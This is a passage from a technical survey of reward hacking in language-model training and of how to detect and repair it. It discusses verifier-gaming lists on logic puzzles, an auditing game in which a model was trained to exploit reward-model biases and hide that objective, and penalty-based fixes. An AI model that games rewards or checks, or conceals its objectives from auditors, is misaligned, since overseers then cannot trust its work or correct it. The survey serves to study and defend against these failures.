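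The detector cost about five cents per run in model fees. It was better at finding when exploitation began than at naming the cause. In the lexical run on HealthBench, the reward favoured closing phrases such as "feel free". The detector found that phrase but described the problem as growing length. The team scored the detector only on the six runs with exploitation, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm on runs without exploitation.

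Testing the detector requires a trusted measure, although running it does not. Researchers can get one by planting a flaw, because they know exactly what they added, but each flaw requires an extra training run. Designers could test their monitoring of a learned reward this way, for instance by adding a phrase mostly to the chosen answers, as Yang and colleagues did. Detecting a planted phrase wouldn't show that the monitoring can find a subtler flaw.

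### Changing a task's surface but not its logic

For some tasks, designers can detect exploitation without a second score by changing details that shouldn't matter and checking whether the policy's answer still works. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars and direction of several trains and asks for a rule that explains the directions, such as that a train goes east if it has a red car.

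A simple verifier checks whether the proposed rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle. A list such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" also passes, although it explains nothing. To catch such answers, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars, kept their colours and other properties, and ran the verifier again on the same answer. A rule about red cars still passed, but the list failed because it referred to names that no longer existed.

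OpenAI's GPT-5 models and the open model Olmo 3, which were all trained with verifiers of some kind, sometimes gave such lists. The GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral models, which were not, never did. Together, the models produced 40 of these shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some lists looked like rules because they named individual cars, which makes them harder for a human reader to spot.

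These models differ in many ways besides their training with verifiers, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of the same model, one with the simple verifier and the other with the verifier that renames the objects. The gap between the two checks grew only for the first copy.

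The test takes very little compute, since it runs a program twice on one answer. It should also produce almost no false alarms here, because renaming can't invalidate a correct general rule. It needs no separate measure of quality, but the designers must know of a change that leaves the correct answer intact.

Rewording a question without changing its meaning or difficulty is easy in formal logic but harder in ordinary language. The test also detects only shortcuts that the change breaks. Replacing the names in a question, for example, would not expose a policy that pads its answers to satisfy a length rule, because the padding would stay the same. The study covers one kind of puzzle and a hand-written verifier, so it is evidence about exploitation of a fixed rule, not of a learned reward.

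### Auditing a trained model

A policy trained on a flawed reward may behave well on most prompts, and testers may not know where to look for the problem. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 Anthropic exercise in which one team trained a language model with a hidden flaw of this kind and four auditing teams tried to find it.

Researchers invented 52 reward model biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained a model on artificial documents that presented these biases as real research findings, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. Afterwards, it also exploited the other five more often, as well as new biases described in a prompt. It had therefore learned a general habit of producing whatever its documents described reward models as favouring. The researchers also trained it not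 to reveal this when questioned.

Three of the four teams had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find it. The successful teams found the objective by locating the small share of documents about reward-model biases. Some of their clues came from sparse-autoencoder features that were highly active on those documents, and others came from deceptive prompts that elicited information from the model. The fastest team used sparse autoencoders, but a simpler search for documents with related meanings could have led to the same result.

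This is encouraging for developers, who have the same access as the successful teams, but the game may have been unrealistically easy for those teams because the biases were stated outright in the documents. In a dataset labelled by the length rule, the preference for longer answers appears only as a pattern across thousands of pairs. On the other hand, the deliberate training in concealment made the game harder than many real cases would be.

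Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, using preference pairs instead of reinforcement learning. Before concealment training, an automated questioner could get the model to attribute its odd habits to reward-model biases. Afterwards, the model almost never did so, even when the questioner was told the biases. The original study had obtained some information in 1.2% of attempts by having the model write the user's side of the conversation, and in 11.4% by having it continue a text about the assistant. Both methods failed almost completely in the replication.

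Sheshadri and colleagues got a better lead from the model's internal activations. One of the 20 most active sparse-autoencoder features was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimal places or by recommending films. But in the original Llama model, the same feature also responds to text about chemistry and technology, so an auditor who relied on it would get false alarms. The researchers already knew what they were looking for and ran no auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team without that knowledge.

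Audits take a lot of skilled labour. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a later post about automating them, points out that people can't play the same auditing game twice, because they already know the answer. Researchers have therefore moved towards automated auditors and larger sets of test models. *AuditBench* (2026), for example, compares auditing tools across models with many different hidden behaviours. In a game, the team that trained the model can confirm or reject each finding, but in a real audit nobody has the answers, so auditors have to decide for themselves whether an odd behaviour is a fault, and they can't be sure they have found everything.

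### When the labelling rule was the only measure

Many projects use heuristic labels because they have no better measure. Running the same heuristic on the policy's new answers can expose a shortcut the reward model has learned, but not the heuristic's own blind spots. A second reward model trained on the same labels doesn't expose them either, because it inherits the same errors.

The designers therefore need a second measure, but it can use far less data than training did. For example, people could compare the policy's answers with the starting policy's on 400 prompts at each of ten points during training. Each win rate would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a fall from 60% to 50%. At about a dollar per judgement, the low end of Lambert's prices, the 4,000 judgements would cost about $4,000. The judges should know the intended goal but not the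 labelling rule or the learned reward.

A random sample of this size measures typical quality but will often miss rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, 400 judgements have about a one-in-three chance of including an example. Having people also read some of the answers with the highest learned reward is worthwhile, since exploits tend to be more common among them. Comparing early and late answers, as Wang and colleagues' detector does, can also suggest what to check. But a new behaviour isn't necessarily bad, so someone still has to judge it against the goal.

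Questions with known answers take less work to check. A project that labels preference pairs by length could set aside a few hundred factual questions, such as who governs South Africa, and track the share the policy answers correctly during training. If answers keep getting longer while accuracy falls, the designers know that something is wrong. These questions won't show whether the policy has become rude or gives worse advice.

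Another hand-written rule can help detect exploitation if its blind spots differ from those of the labelling rule. A language-model judge can check for more problems, but the Arena-Hard results show why designers should first test it on human-labelled pairs, especially pairs on which people and the labelling rule disagree.

The second measure also loses value if designers optimise against it. Suppose they train 100 equally good policies, obtain 400 judgements on each and keep the one with the highest win rate. That win rate will be about 6 percentage points too high on average, by luck alone. Collecting new judgements on the chosen policy corrects this.

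Without a second measure, designers can still limit the risk by optimising less, for instance by stopping early or using best-of-n with a small n, but they have no good way to tell how much optimisation is too much. Fitting the curves of Gao and colleagues requires gold scores, and a KL limit that was safe in another project may be too loose for a different reward model, dataset or training method.

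## Repairing a reward once a shortcut is found

Designers can repair a reward by obtaining new labels, changing how the reward model is trained, correcting its scores, or adding penalties while training the policy. Fixing an error inherited from wrong labels requires new information, but better use of the old labels may weaken a shortcut that some training pairs already contradict.

### New labels where the policy goes wrong

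Some repairs to the labels only remove pairs, as length balancing and ALMoST's heuristic filter do. Others add pairs that the reward model gets wrong, which designers can find by search before they train a policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, get the new pairs from the policy itself. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts from a hand-written reward function and learns a correction g:

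repaired reward = hand-written reward + g.

The correction is a neural network, and it starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record k trajectories from this policy and k from a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Collect a preference for every pair of one trajectory from each policy, which makes k² comparisons.
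4. Fit g again to all the preferences collected so far.

If the policy exploits the reward, its trajectories will usually lose these comparisons. The correction g can then fix the scores by raising the preferred trajectory's score or lowering the other's. The researchers assume that hand-written rewards mostly err by scoring bad behaviour too highly, so their loss favours lowering. It penalises any correction to a pair that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly. When the hand-written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the loss penalises only corrections to the preferred trajectory. Both penalties shrink over the rounds, so g can eventually fix other kinds of error too.

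The team tested the method on four simulated tasks with known flaws.

| Task | Flaw in the hand-written reward | What the agent learns to do | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Measures average speed instead of travel time | Self-driving cars block the on-ramp to keep the highway fast | 361 |
| Pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected | 6,241 |
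| Insulin | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced better policies than rewards learned from scratch on every task except traffic, where the two were equal. In the tomato task, two rounds took 722 comparisons. A reward learned from scratch with 1,800 comparisons still gave the agent credit for every step on a tomato's square instead of only for watering it, so the agent stayed beside one tomato.

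Much of the advantage came from the reference policy. A rival method corrected the same hand-written reward but compared the exploiting policy's trajectories only with each other. In the tomato task, those trajectories all went to the sprinkler, so the labels carried no information about tomatoes elsewhere and the agent never learned to visit them. The reference policy only had to behave differently from the exploiting policy, so a randomly initialised one worked about as well.

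These results come from favourable conditions. A program generated every preference from the true reward, with some random errors, so the labels had no blind spots. If the traffic labels had come from a rule that preferred higher average speed, they would have favoured blocking the on-ramp in every round of the loop.

### Training the reward model differently

New labels cost time and money, so other researchers try to get more out of the old ones. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, reduce the influence of pairs that the reward model seems to rank by surface features. For each training pair, a program rewrites the chosen answer by fixed rules that strip formatting, cut repetition, shorten the text or make the tone more neutral. It then compares the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one before and after the rewrite. The pair's weight in the loss is

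weight = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where s is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty if the rewritten answer falls behind. If an answer leads by 1.2 points with its headings and lists and by 0.8 without them, s is 0.4 and the pair keeps 60% of its weight.

The program recalculates the weights during training because the reward model's reliance on a feature changes as it learns. On the RM-Bench benchmark, a model based on Qwen3-4B scored 69.0% with ordinary training, 73.1% with continually updated weights, and 66.4% with weights calculated once before training.

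The gains were largest on the benchmark's hard pairs, where surface features are a poor guide. Accuracy there rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, the level expected from guessing, for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench 2, the larger model barely improved, from 67.9% to 68.0%. The team didn't train any policies on these reward models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward models are harder to exploit.

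Designers have to choose the rewriting rules beforehand, so this method addresses only shortcuts they can name. It also can't repair an error inherited from a length rule, because every chosen answer would be the longer one and all the pairs could get the minimum weight. Multiplying every pair's loss by 0.1 leaves the best-fitting reward unchanged.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, also start from a list of suspected features, such as length, tone and flattery. A simple rule or a language model measures each one. Their loss requires a wider score gap between two answers that are alike in these features, which pushes the reward model to find some other difference between them. It also adds a penalty proportional to

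Σⱼ (correlation between the reward and feature j)²,

calculated over each batch of training examples. A correlation of 0.5 costs 25 times as much as one of 0.1.

They report more accurate reward models on unfamiliar data and policies that depend less on the listed shortcuts. But the penalty applies equally to correlations that reflect real quality. If accurate answers in the data tend to be longer, a reward that tracks accuracy will correlate with length and be penalized. Each batch also mixes answers to different prompts, so lowering the correlation across the batch could strengthen a length preference among answers to the same prompt, as happened when Lamparth and colleagues tested length calibration.

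A third method needs no list of features. Yang and colleagues, who planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in their training data, built a reward model that divides its internal representation of an answer into two parts. Only the first part determines the reward. A separate predictor is trained to recover the preference label from the second part, and the representation is trained to make that predictor fail. A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so the model can't discard the information it doesn't use for the reward. An added penalty limits how much information the first part holds. The researchers intend length, style and other irrelevant features to end up in the second part.

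When the training data contained the planted phrase, this model ranked 70.6% of the altered test pairs correctly, compared with 59.2% for a standard reward model. Its accuracy was only 1.7 points higher without the phrase. After PPO on mathematics problems, a policy trained with this model gave the right final answer 74.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for a policy trained with a standard reward model and 66.9% before PPO.

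Accuracy on preference pairs alone is a poor test of a repair. The same experiment included an earlier design that limits information but doesn't divide it into two parts. It was 66.1% accurate on preference pairs, close to the standard model's 67.9%, but PPO training on its scores cut the share of correct answers to 48.0%.

The resistance to the planted phrase is encouraging but hard to explain, because the phrase predicted the training labels well and the loss favours putting anything predictive into the first part. The limit on information may have helped, but the loss doesn't identify which predictive features are irrelevant to the intended goal. If the labels came from a length rule, length would be the most predictive feature, and the loss would favour keeping it.

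### Subtracting a trend from the scores

Designers who can't retrain the reward model can correct its output instead. Huang and colleagues used post-hoc calibration to correct for length. The method requires designers to specify which feature to correct for, and it can remove reward for real quality along with the bias.

Suppose a reward model adds b points per 100 words regardless of quality, while the quality it measures correctly also rises by c points per 100 words. Scores then rise by b + c points per 100 words, and the correction subtracts all of that increase. This is right only if c is zero, meaning that among the answers used to estimate the trend, longer ones are on average no better than shorter ones.

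In the earlier worked example, a reward that measured only length was right on 94% of the mixed pairs with exactly one correct answer. Subtracting the length trend from that reward leaves no signal, so its accuracy on those pairs falls to 50%. The correction would also have removed the incentive for padding that eventually ruined the policy, so whether it helps depends on how hard the designers optimise the policy against the reward.

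The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured lists about as often as people did, so subtracting the whole trend would move the models away from people's preferences. A better correction would estimate how much people value the feature, using pairs of responses that differ in little else, and subtract only the part of the model's preference that exceeds theirs. This requires human judgements, which subtracting the whole trend does not.

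### Written criteria with fixed signs

Designers can also replace the single learned score with a weighted sum of written criteria:

reward = w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · clarity + w₃ · flattery + …

A language model grades each criterion, and the designers fit the weights to preference labels. This reward is much easier to inspect than one with billions of parameters, but the fitted weights can still reward the wrong thing. Suppose labellers chose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The best-fitting weight for flattery would then be positive and, as with jargon, optimisation could turn a slight imbalance in the labels into a strong preference.

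The designers know that flattery shouldn't earn reward, so they can require its weight to be zero or negative. In this example, the constrained fit would set the weight to zero, and the policy would neither gain nor lose reward by flattering. The constraint applies only to the flattery criterion, so if flattering answers also tend to be warm, some of the weight may shift to a related criterion such as warmth.

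Omissions are harder to fix. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that written criteria reward only what their writers thought to include, whereas a reward model can learn qualities that are hard to put into words. They therefore keep the reward model and write down only its faults.

### Penalties that change during training

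Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward that the policy receives:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 · (number of active penalties that the answer triggers).

Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores. It looks for bad habits among answers that scored above the average for their prompt, because training reinforces those answers. It can add one penalty at a time, such as a penalty for asking several questions in one reply. A smaller model checks each new answer against the current list, and the program drops a penalty when no answer triggers it any more. The method can respond to shortcuts that nobody named in advance, but only after the policy has started using them.

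Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks. The first was replying to people in counselling, with a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. The second was writing short stories, with a reward model trained on human preferences between stories. The table gives scores on separate benchmarks, from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories. "Late" is the average over the last 50 of 200 training steps.

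| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, late | Stories, best | Stories, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, "Okay" spread the same way at first and declined only after a penalty covered it.

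Language models graded both benchmarks, and the one used for the main results had also written the penalties. Two other language models regraded the counselling conversations and found an advantage at least as large, so favouritism by the original grader is unlikely to explain the result. The regrading doesn't show that psychologists or patients would agree.

The penalties didn't end exploitation completely. Benchmark scores still fell slightly after their peak, and the policy may have kept producing variants of earlier exploits. Five of the 20 counselling penalties, added between steps 25 and 177, describe nearly the same fault, unrequested explanations of why a technique works or a symptom matters. Either the policy produced forms of explanation that the earlier penalties didn't cover, or the language model wrote redundant penalties. In the second case, the policy is penalized several times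 for one fault and may learn to avoid explanations that a patient would find useful.

### Retraining on the exploits

On the counselling task, Baldo and colleagues tried to use the penalties to correct the reward model itself, so that the penalties would no longer be needed. They made about 15,000 new pairs from answers written during training. In each pair, the chosen answer triggered no penalties and had a high score from the original reward model, while the rejected answer to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so.

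The retrained reward model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.61%, against 78.48% for the original, and it was again open to exploitation. When the team trained a policy on it without penalties, the benchmark score rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising.

A separate run with changing penalties on the new reward model produced 15 penalties, which the researchers describe as mostly different from the first 20. Some of the new habits were the reverse of the old ones, such as ending a conversation with the single word "Night." Many of the original penalties were for unnecessary length, so the chosen answers in the new pairs were probably shorter on average. The retrained model may have learned from them to reward brevity itself.

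Other habits appear again in the second list: several questions in one reply, long restatements of what the person has just said, and explanations of clinical reasons. The retraining therefore seems to have left some of the targeted faults in place, which could not be seen from the nearly identical test accuracy.

How the team labelled the new pairs also limits what the result can show. A rule, rather than a psychologist, marked the penalty-free, high-scoring answer as chosen, so these were heuristic labels with their own blind spots. Because the rule relied on the original reward model's scores, an exploit that nobody had yet listed could appear in the chosen answers, and the new labels would then reinforce it. The experiment is good evidence that one round of retraining on known exploits isn't enough, but weaker evidence about repeated rounds with fresh human labels.

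### Whether repairs converge

These results can be read as showing that each repair removes an error, so enough repairs will produce a sound reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide the best support for this view. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, new policies trained from different random starting points on the finished rewards did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Longer training did no harm in the traffic task and helped in the pandemic task, but performance in the insulin task eventually deteriorated. The Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues also support this view, since new labels corrected the exploits as long as the reward model kept learning.

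There is also a proof of convergence, but its guarantee is weak. With unlimited, error-free preferences of a particular kind, the repaired reward leads to a policy at least as good as the reference policy, which is a very low standard if the reference policy acts at random.

Baldo and colleagues take the opposing view, concluding from their retraining experiment that a repair mostly moves the exploit elsewhere. They argue that designers need to keep finding and penalising new exploits while the policy trains. Tien and colleagues' robot experiment is also evidence against easy convergence, because 50 rounds of new labels on the policy's own behaviour still produced poor policies, though this was a small preliminary test.

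Both views can be right about different reward models. Suppose a policy always pursues the largest undeserved reward it can reach. If the largest is worth 3 points and the next 0.5, repairing the first removes most of the incentive to exploit, but if the next is worth 2.9, the repair removes almost none. A planted phrase is a single large error by design, so testing repairs on one makes them look effective. Without penalties, the average reply at the end of training with the counselling reward model showed more than four of the listed habits at once, which suggests that this reward model had many errors of similar size.

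The source of the labels also matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took new labels from the true reward after every policy change, whereas Baldo and colleagues retrained once, on labels from a rule. To test more fairly whether repairs converge for chat assistants, researchers could have people label each new policy's answers, retrain the reward model on those labels, and repeat the process several times. If repairs converge, each new policy should take longer to start exploiting the reward and lose less quality when it does.
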